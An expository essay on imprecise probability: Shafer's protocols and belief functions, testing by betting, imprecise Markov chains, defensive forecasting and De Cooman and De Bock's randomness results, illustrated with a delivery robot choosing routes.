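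In a *Comment* on the article, Shafer (2021) called bringing imprecise probability into mainstream statistics "a welcome move". When he began studying statistics in the early 1970s, he took it for granted that only some events have numerical probabilities, and he thought nearly everyone agreed. He now thinks the growing popularity of imprecise probability may be a return to the common sense of Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, the leading French mathematician of the 1760s. D'Alembert thought we could calculate probabilities in games of chance and estimate them roughly in matters such as insurance, but that mathematical demonstration was rare or impossible in history, medicine, law and business.

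Shafer's objection, which he has made since 1985, is that updating on an event is legitimate only if a protocol singled it out beforehand as something we might learn at that point. For three tosses of a coin, the protocol is a tree with eight paths. An event is any set of paths, so there are 2⁸ = 256 events. Before the last toss there are seven situations: one at the start, two after the first toss and four after the second. Shafer concludes that we will never condition on the other 249 events. Eight of these are single complete paths, which we do learn, but only when nothing is left to predict. With ten tosses there are 1,023 situations before the last toss, while the number of events has 309 digits.

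"At least one of the first two tosses landed heads" is one of the events that the tree leaves out. Suppose the coin is fair and somebody tells us that this event happened. The probability that both tosses landed heads depends on how our informant decided what to tell us. If the informant had promised to tell us whether there was at least one head, the probability is 1/3. If the informant picked one of the two tosses at random and reported that it was heads, the probability is 1/2, even though we know in both cases that there was at least one head.

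Bayesians often reply that we should condition on everything we have learned, including the fact that we learned it. Shafer accepts this but thinks it proves his point, since such conditioning requires a probability model of the entire learning process. He calls it "deceptive" to leave that requirement implicit, because stating it makes clear that we often can't meet it.

Imprecise probability can relax the requirement somewhat. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* uses a vacuous lower prevision to represent ignorance of how information reaches us, and applies this to the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door that doesn't hide it. If the contestant has chosen correctly, the host can open either of the other two doors, and we know nothing about how he decides. The probability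 that the prize is behind the remaining door then lies between 1/2 and 1, so the contestant never lowers his chances by switching. This analysis requires us to know in advance what the host might do, but not how probable each action is. Shafer says we need other tools for evidence that nobody foresaw, and mentions Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 proposals for combining evidence and the theory of belief functions.

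### Questions with and without repetition

At the 2008 school, Shafer had shown SIPTA's students how such a tool might work. (Enrique Miranda's survey of Walley's theory at the same school compared it with other approaches, including Shafer and Vovk's.) Shafer proposed asking whether the question and the data have a repetitive structure. This is more concrete than asking whether a probability is objective or subjective, as people had done since Siméon-Denis Poisson drew that distinction in 1837. He made the same proposal in Tokyo that February, in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*. When questions of the same kind keep recurring, as with daily rain forecasts, a forecaster can give good probabilities without assuming any model of the weather. Otherwise, we have to weigh the evidence we have.

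One of Shafer's examples asks whether he paid his dues for coffee. Joe says that he did, and Bill says that he didn't. Each witness is reliable with probability 0.7, and a reliable witness tells the truth. If their reliabilities are independent, then before they speak the probability is 0.49 that both are reliable, 0.21 that only Joe is, 0.21 that only Bill is, and 0.09 that neither is. Since they contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.51, gives a degree of belief of 0.41 that Shafer paid and 0.41 that he didn't, with 0.18 uncommitted. "He paid" therefore has a lower probability of 0.41 and an upper probability of 0.59.

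Shafer justifies the calculation with Cournot's principle. We must judge that what Joe and Bill said, apart from showing that they are not both reliable, would not help anybody beat the probabilities for their reliability. We make this judgement after hearing them, and it replaces a protocol that lists in advance what they might say. The judgement is hard to test because the same two witnesses will not contradict each other about coffee many times.

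SIPTA's scope included both of Shafer's theories, belief functions and game-theoretic probability. Its announcement of ISIPTA '03 defined imprecise probability broadly enough to include belief functions. Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022) also class both theories as imprecise probability in *Probability and statistics*, their introduction to a journal issue in Shafer's honour. They explain that Shafer credits de Finetti with the insight that probability is inseparable from betting, but differs from him in thinking of betting as something that unfolds over time as people learn, which is why he needs a protocol.

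### Betting as a test

In his later talks to these researchers, Shafer turned to testing. On 4 July 2019, he gave a talk at ISIPTA in Ghent titled "Let's replace p-values with betting outcomes!" A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Shafer published his argument for replacing it in *Testing by betting* (2021). A scientist chooses a payoff that cannot be negative and buys it for its expected value under the hypothesis. The factor by which the bet multiplies the money at risk measures the evidence against the hypothesis. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Winnings from one experiment can finance a bet on the next, so a factor of 5 followed by a factor of 20 gives 100.

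In December 2020 Shafer gave four online lectures, titled *Game-theoretic foundations for statistical testing and imprecise probabilities*, for the SIPTA school. He began with testing predictions by betting against them, then covered betting protocols, and only after that based probability theory on betting. The last lecture was on making and testing predictions with imprecise probabilities.

Shafer returned to Ghent in October 2023 to speak on Kelly betting with imprecise probabilities. In Kelly betting, a gambler stakes the fraction of his capital that will make it grow fastest in the long run. When the prices are 0.4 and 0.6, a Kelly bettor who thinks heads has a probability of 0.7 stakes a quarter of his capital on heads at each toss. If he thinks the probability is 0.55, he stakes nothing, because neither price is favourable to him.

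Shafer's *Curriculum Vitae* of July 2026 lists no later talk to the Ghent group, ISIPTA or SIPTA, though he lectured on Cournot's principle in Pittsburgh, Munich and Eichstätt in 2024. In July 2026 he set out a revised version of the principle in *On testing by imaginary betting*, an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*. He acknowledges there that events of small probability happen all the time. Every lottery has a winning ticket, and each exact value of a continuously varying quantity has probability zero.

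Shafer's remedy is to test a forecaster, which may be a theory, a person or an AI, with imaginary bets. The forecaster may state probabilities for everything or make only limited offers, so the method covers imprecise forecasts too. Since we must place each bet before seeing the outcome, we can't pick out the winning lottery ticket afterwards and call its success a surprise. If we multiply our stake by a large factor, we discredit the forecaster. The factor required depends partly on the players' reputations. Shafer finds careful betting over many rounds more persuasive than a lucky guess.

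The revised principle also limits what we may predict. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, we may predict that he will withstand a similar one. Shafer calls this a kind of induction. The principle is stricter than the version he taught in 2008 because it covers only strategies that somebody has already tried. If a forecaster has no record, we have no grounds for predictions, even if his prices are coherent.

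## What does the combination offer an AI system with partial knowledge?

De Cooman and Hermans published their comparison of the two theories in *Artificial Intelligence* and gave AI researchers a reason to care about it. They point out that Bayesians always have a best choice, however little they know. This applies to an AI system too, because it acts on its beliefs. An AI system that uses lower and upper previsions can leave some options unranked.

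Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road or a shortcut over a bridge. The shortcut saves 10 minutes if the bridge is open and adds 10 if it is closed. A robot that gives "open" a probability of 0.51 expects to save 0.2 minutes, so it takes the shortcut, whether the 0.51 comes from thousands of crossings or from a guess. If the robot knows only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected saving could be anything from −2 to 2 minutes, so it can't tell which route is better. If experience narrows the interval to between 0.55 and 0.65, the expected saving is at least 1 minute, so the robot takes the shortcut.

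Choice functions, which *Imprecision in stochastic processes* (de Cooman, 2019) placed alongside lower previsions and credal sets, can return several options without deciding between them. A robot choosing a route must still act, so its designer has to add a rule for these cases, such as keeping to the usual road or asking a person. Returning several options is useful only if the system has a sensible rule for what to do next.

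Some AI methods already used imprecise probabilities in 2008. In probabilistic logic, premises often fix only a range: if A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.6, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Credal networks are Bayesian networks with imprecise conditional probabilities. Neither method requires a betting game. De Cooman and Hermans thought the main obstacle to wider use was the difficulty of the mathematics and the amount of computation required, and they hoped their imprecise probability trees would reduce both.

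### Predicting several steps ahead

Their main example of a saving is the imprecise Markov chain. In an ordinary Markov chain, a system moves between states, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current state. An imprecise Markov chain has a credal set for each state instead of a single distribution.

Suppose that each hour our robot is either at its depot or out. If it is at the depot, the probability that it will be there an hour later is between 0.2 and 0.4. If it is out, the probability that it will be at the depot an hour later is between 0.5 and 0.9. The robot is at the depot now. What is the lower probability that it will be there in two hours?

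We work backwards, as in any imprecise probability tree. With one hour left, the lower probability is 0.2 if the robot is at the depot and 0.5 if it is out. We now treat these two numbers as payoffs and find their smallest expected value over the first hour. Being at the depot has the smaller payoff, so the worst case gives it the highest probability allowed, 0.4:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38.

The same method with the largest values gives an upper probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80.

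For an ordinary chain, we compute one weighted average per state per hour. Here we compute two, one for each end of the interval, and keep the smaller. With more than two states, we solve a small optimisation problem for each state instead. The work grows in proportion to the number of hours, as it does for an ordinary chain. Searching through the compatible probability trees would mean checking eight trees for two hours and more than two billion for five.

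The reduction in computation applies to the number of steps but not to the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no features of a robot's surroundings give more than a billion states, and each step of the recursion has to deal with all of them. An ordinary Markov chain has the same problem. De Cooman and Hermans said only that their method might offer lessons for credal networks.

The recursion can also give the wrong bounds if the probabilities are fixed but unknown. In the calculation above, the worst case used a probability of 0.4 for staying at the depot in the first hour and 0.2 in the second, which is reasonable if the probability may change from hour to hour. If it is fixed, we have to use the same number for both hours, and the bounds become 0.4375 and 0.76. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguish these two models and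 a third based on Shafer and Vovk's game. They point out that the first two can give different results for anything more than one step ahead.

Krak and colleagues proved, however, that all three versions give the same lower and upper values for the expected time until the system reaches a chosen set of states, and for the probability that it ever does. For example, if our robot is out, its expected time to reach the depot is between about 1.1 hours (1/0.9) and 2 hours (1/0.5) under all three versions. Their result assumes that we can choose the probabilities for each state separately.

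### Testing a system that reports intervals

Shafer and Vovk's game can also test a system's intervals. A Skeptic who gets rich by buying at the system's upper prices and selling at its lower ones discredits the forecasts.

Suppose the system forecasts 0.4 to 0.6 for heads on every toss of a coin, and Skeptic suspects that the probability is 0.7. Before each toss, he spends a quarter of his capital on tickets for heads at 0.6, like the Kelly bettor described earlier. A head multiplies his capital by 7/6 and a tail by 3/4. If 210 of 300 tosses land heads, he ends with about 650 times his starting capital.

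Forecasts can fail even when the share of heads falls inside the interval. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, half the tosses land heads, but Skeptic can buy tickets only on the tosses where heads is due and win every time. De Cooman and De Bock prove more generally that if a computer program can generate an infinite sequence in which heads and tails both keep occurring, then the only constant interval that withstands every computable betting strategy is the one from 0 to 1.

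The proof of De Cooman and Hermans's weak law of large numbers gives a test that does not require Skeptic to guess the right probability. Suppose Forecaster accepts one gamble per round, and his gain or loss is never more than B. Skeptic takes the other side and stakes a fixed fraction of his capital, so that a gain of g for Forecaster multiplies Skeptic's capital by 1 − δg. The logarithm of 1 + t is at least t − t² when t is between −1/2 and 1/2. So if Forecaster's average gain over N rounds is below −ε, the logarithm of Skeptic's final capital (starting from 1) is at least

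Nδε − Nδ²B².

This is largest when δ = ε/(2B²), where it equals Nε²/(4B²). Skeptic then multiplies his capital by at least exp(Nε²/(4B²)), so the upper probability of an average loss above ε is at most exp(−Nε²/(4B²)), which is the weak law's bound.

De Cooman and Hermans turn the bound into a score by replacing ε with Forecaster's actual average loss. A score near zero is evidence against him. In the example with 210 heads, Forecaster sold tickets at 0.6 and lost an average of 0.1 per toss, so his score is exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. This is weak evidence compared with Skeptic's factor of 650, because the bound has to cover every pattern of gains and losses with the same average. The bound would guarantee that factor only after about 2,600 tosses.

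The score depends only on forecasts the system made in situations that arose, so it satisfies the statistician Philip Dawid's Prequential Principle, and we can apply it even to a system that never worked out what it would have said in other situations. A weakness is that the best fraction δ depends on the final average loss, which Skeptic could not have known when he placed his bets. To meet Shafer's requirement of choosing the strategy in advance, we have to fix ε before the first round.

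Neither test rewards a system for giving informative intervals. A system that always reports the vacuous interval from 0 to 1 can never lose money. Wider intervals are safer, so a designer who judges a system only by whether it passes these tests will encourage wide ones. The designer also needs to reward narrow intervals, for instance by comparing interval widths only among systems that pass the same tests.

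A wide interval still excludes some sequences of outcomes, unless it is the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. De Cooman and De Bock prove that for any smaller constant interval, the sequences that withstand every computable betting strategy form a meagre set, which is small in a topological sense. The same is true of a single probability. They therefore see the important distinction as between vacuous forecasts and all others, rather than between precise and imprecise ones.

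### Shafer's challenge

Shafer himself has questioned whether forecasters need intervals. On a slide about forecasting "under repetition with feedback" in *Betting interpretations of probability*, Shafer (2010) writes, "Non-additivity is not needed." (Lower and upper probabilities are non-additive because those of heads and tails need not add up to 1.) His reason is defensive forecasting, a method that produces a single probability each time and can defeat a wide range of betting strategies.

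Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, consider events that either happen (y = 1) or don't (y = 0). In each round, Skeptic first announces a function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is p, and a negative number means selling. Forecaster then chooses p, and Reality chooses y. Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). If S is continuous, Forecaster can always prevent a gain:

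- If S(p) is zero for some p, he forecasts that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, he forecasts 1. Skeptic buys tickets at a price of 1 and cannot profit.
- If S is negative everywhere, he forecasts 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and cannot profit.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere in between, so these cases cover every possibility. The proof assumes nothing about Reality, who may be trying to make the forecasts fail.

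The forecasts are only as good as the test they are designed to pass. Suppose Skeptic checks only whether events happen as often, on average, as the forecasts imply. Forecaster can pass by forecasting 1 whenever the number of events so far is above the sum of his forecasts, and 0 whenever it is below. The two totals never differ by more than 1, but his forecasts are useless.

A better test checks calibration, meaning that events given a probability near 0.7 should happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Vovk and colleagues average many betting strategies, each of which looks for errors near one value of p, and simplify the result to

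S(p) = sum over past rounds of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and yᵢ are past forecasts and outcomes, and K gives more weight to forecasts close to p. Suppose events happened too often after forecasts near 0.7 and too rarely after forecasts near 0.8. Then S is positive near 0.7 and negative near 0.8, and Forecaster picks a value in between where it is zero. As Shafer put it in Tokyo in 2008, Forecaster chooses the probability where calibration has been best so far. The weights can also depend on other data, such as today's air pressure, so that the forecasts don't ignore useful information.

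Vovk and colleagues tested defensive forecasting on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially uses the share of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, then rose towards 1 during the run of ones, with a pause around 0.5. Laplace's rule weights all past bits equally, so its forecasts would have fallen only to about 0.25 and returned to about 0.5 by the end. This was a single artificial data set, so it shows how the method behaves but not how well it would do in practice.

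Continuity matters because of an objection by Dawid. Suppose Reality makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and a Skeptic who buys below 0.5 and sells from 0.5 upwards makes money steadily. But his strategy jumps from buying to selling at 0.5. If he has to change his bet gradually, the bet is zero at some forecast near 0.5, and Forecaster can choose that forecast. A bettor who can measure forecasts only to a limited precision cannot exploit the jump. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) covers strategies with jumps by letting Forecaster randomise. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the main theorem to other kinds of forecasting, including choices among more than two classes.

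Defensive forecasting weakens the case for leaving the robot undecided. If the robot crosses the bridge often, learns each time whether it was open, and makes well-calibrated forecasts, then on days when it forecasts 0.51 it will save about 0.2 minutes on average, so it loses little by acting on that forecast.

### Sequences that defeat every precise program

De Cooman and De Bock argue that some sequences require interval forecasts rather than single probabilities. They call a sequence random for a system of forecasts if no computable strategy lets a bettor become infinitely rich by betting on it at the forecast prices without borrowing. Different definitions of randomness allow somewhat different strategies. De Cooman and colleagues later showed that defining randomness with statistical tests gives the same notions, at least when the forecasts are computable and not degenerate.

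Intervals can be a convenient simplification. Suppose the probability of heads alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. No constant probability works for the resulting sequence, because a bettor can bet on only the odd or only the even tosses. A constant interval works exactly when it contains both 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who doesn't know the pattern can use the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which is less informative than the alternating probabilities but simpler and still correct.

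In this case, a precise forecast would be better if we knew the pattern, but De Cooman and De Bock's main theorem shows that sometimes no computable precise forecast exists. For any interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, there is a sequence that is random for that constant interval but not for any computable system of forecasts whose intervals all stay narrower than some fixed width below 0.2. The sequence is therefore not random for any computable system of precise probabilities.

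The proof, which builds on an idea of Vovk's, goes through a list of all computable forecasting systems and returns to each one infinitely often. On each system's turn, its interval is too narrow to cover all of 0.4 to 0.6, so it leaves a gap near one end, and the proof sets the actual probability of heads in that gap. A bettor who knows the system can exploit the gap on every such turn and grow rich without limit. Nobody can do this against the constant interval from 0.4 to 0.6, because it always contains the actual probability.

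The computability condition is essential. In *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022) proved that for every constant interval of more than one point, some changing system of precise probabilities has exactly the same random sequences. That system is never computable, so the interval can replace precise probabilities that no program could calculate.

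De Cooman and De Bock's theorem is consistent with defensive forecasting, in which a program produces precise forecasts that pass a test whatever Reality does. In defensive forecasting we build the forecaster to defeat a betting strategy already chosen, while in the theorem we build the betting strategy to defeat a forecaster already chosen. A defensive forecaster facing one of their sequences will still pass the test it was built for, but a strategy designed around its program will beat it. If we add that strategy to the test, we get a new program, which another strategy will beat.

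*Predictions as statements and decisions*, by Vovk, describes the same limit from the forecaster's side. Leonid Levin showed in 1976 that some ideal forecasts pass a universal test, but no program can compute them. For a wide class of protocols, each computable law of probability has a computable forecaster whose forecasts obey it. Shafer's claim therefore holds for any suitable test that we can specify in advance, and a designer can check only tests of that kind.

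The theorem in De Cooman and De Bock's *Randomness is inherently imprecise* is less useful in practice than the title suggests. It concerns infinite sequences, and a robot could not establish from any finite record that its surroundings produce such a sequence. Like the other Ghent results, it assumes that Forecaster has set his prices for every situation in advance. De Cooman and De Bock present their work as a possible early step towards a statistics that learns imprecise probabilities from finite data.

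### When feedback is missing

Shafer limited his claim to repetition with feedback, which excludes several tasks for an AI system. The robot's two-hour prediction is one such task if the robot must make a whole day's predictions at once, because it then cannot use each result to correct the next forecast, as defensive forecasting requires. Shafer calls probabilities "causal" only if they predict well in the long run without such feedback, and says that they may be non-additive. He also says that forecasts made one step at a time are useful in practice, but that we learn nothing about the phenomena from them, since a defensive forecaster passes his tests however events turn out.

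Another example is a question that different people would compare with different past cases, such as whether a particular bridge will survive a particular flood. Shafer uses belief functions for such questions, as in his coffee dues example. Neither defensive forecasting nor an imprecise probability tree will help a system use evidence that its protocol left out.

Even with feedback and good forecasts, a system may decide badly if its decisions affect the outcomes. Vovk shows how to turn defensive forecasts into decisions by choosing whatever has the smallest expected loss. Under certain conditions, the average loss is in the long run no worse than that of any continuous rule for turning data into decisions. The data and outcomes must stay within bounds, though the system need not know the bounds beforehand, and for some kinds of loss it must randomise. But Vovk interprets these as the decisions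 of a "small" decision maker, whose choices don't affect future outcomes. One robot choosing a route may be small in this sense, but a company that sends thousands of robots over the same bridge may cause the delays it is trying to predict. Its average loss may be no worse than another rule's on the delays that occurred, but following that rule might have led to different delays.
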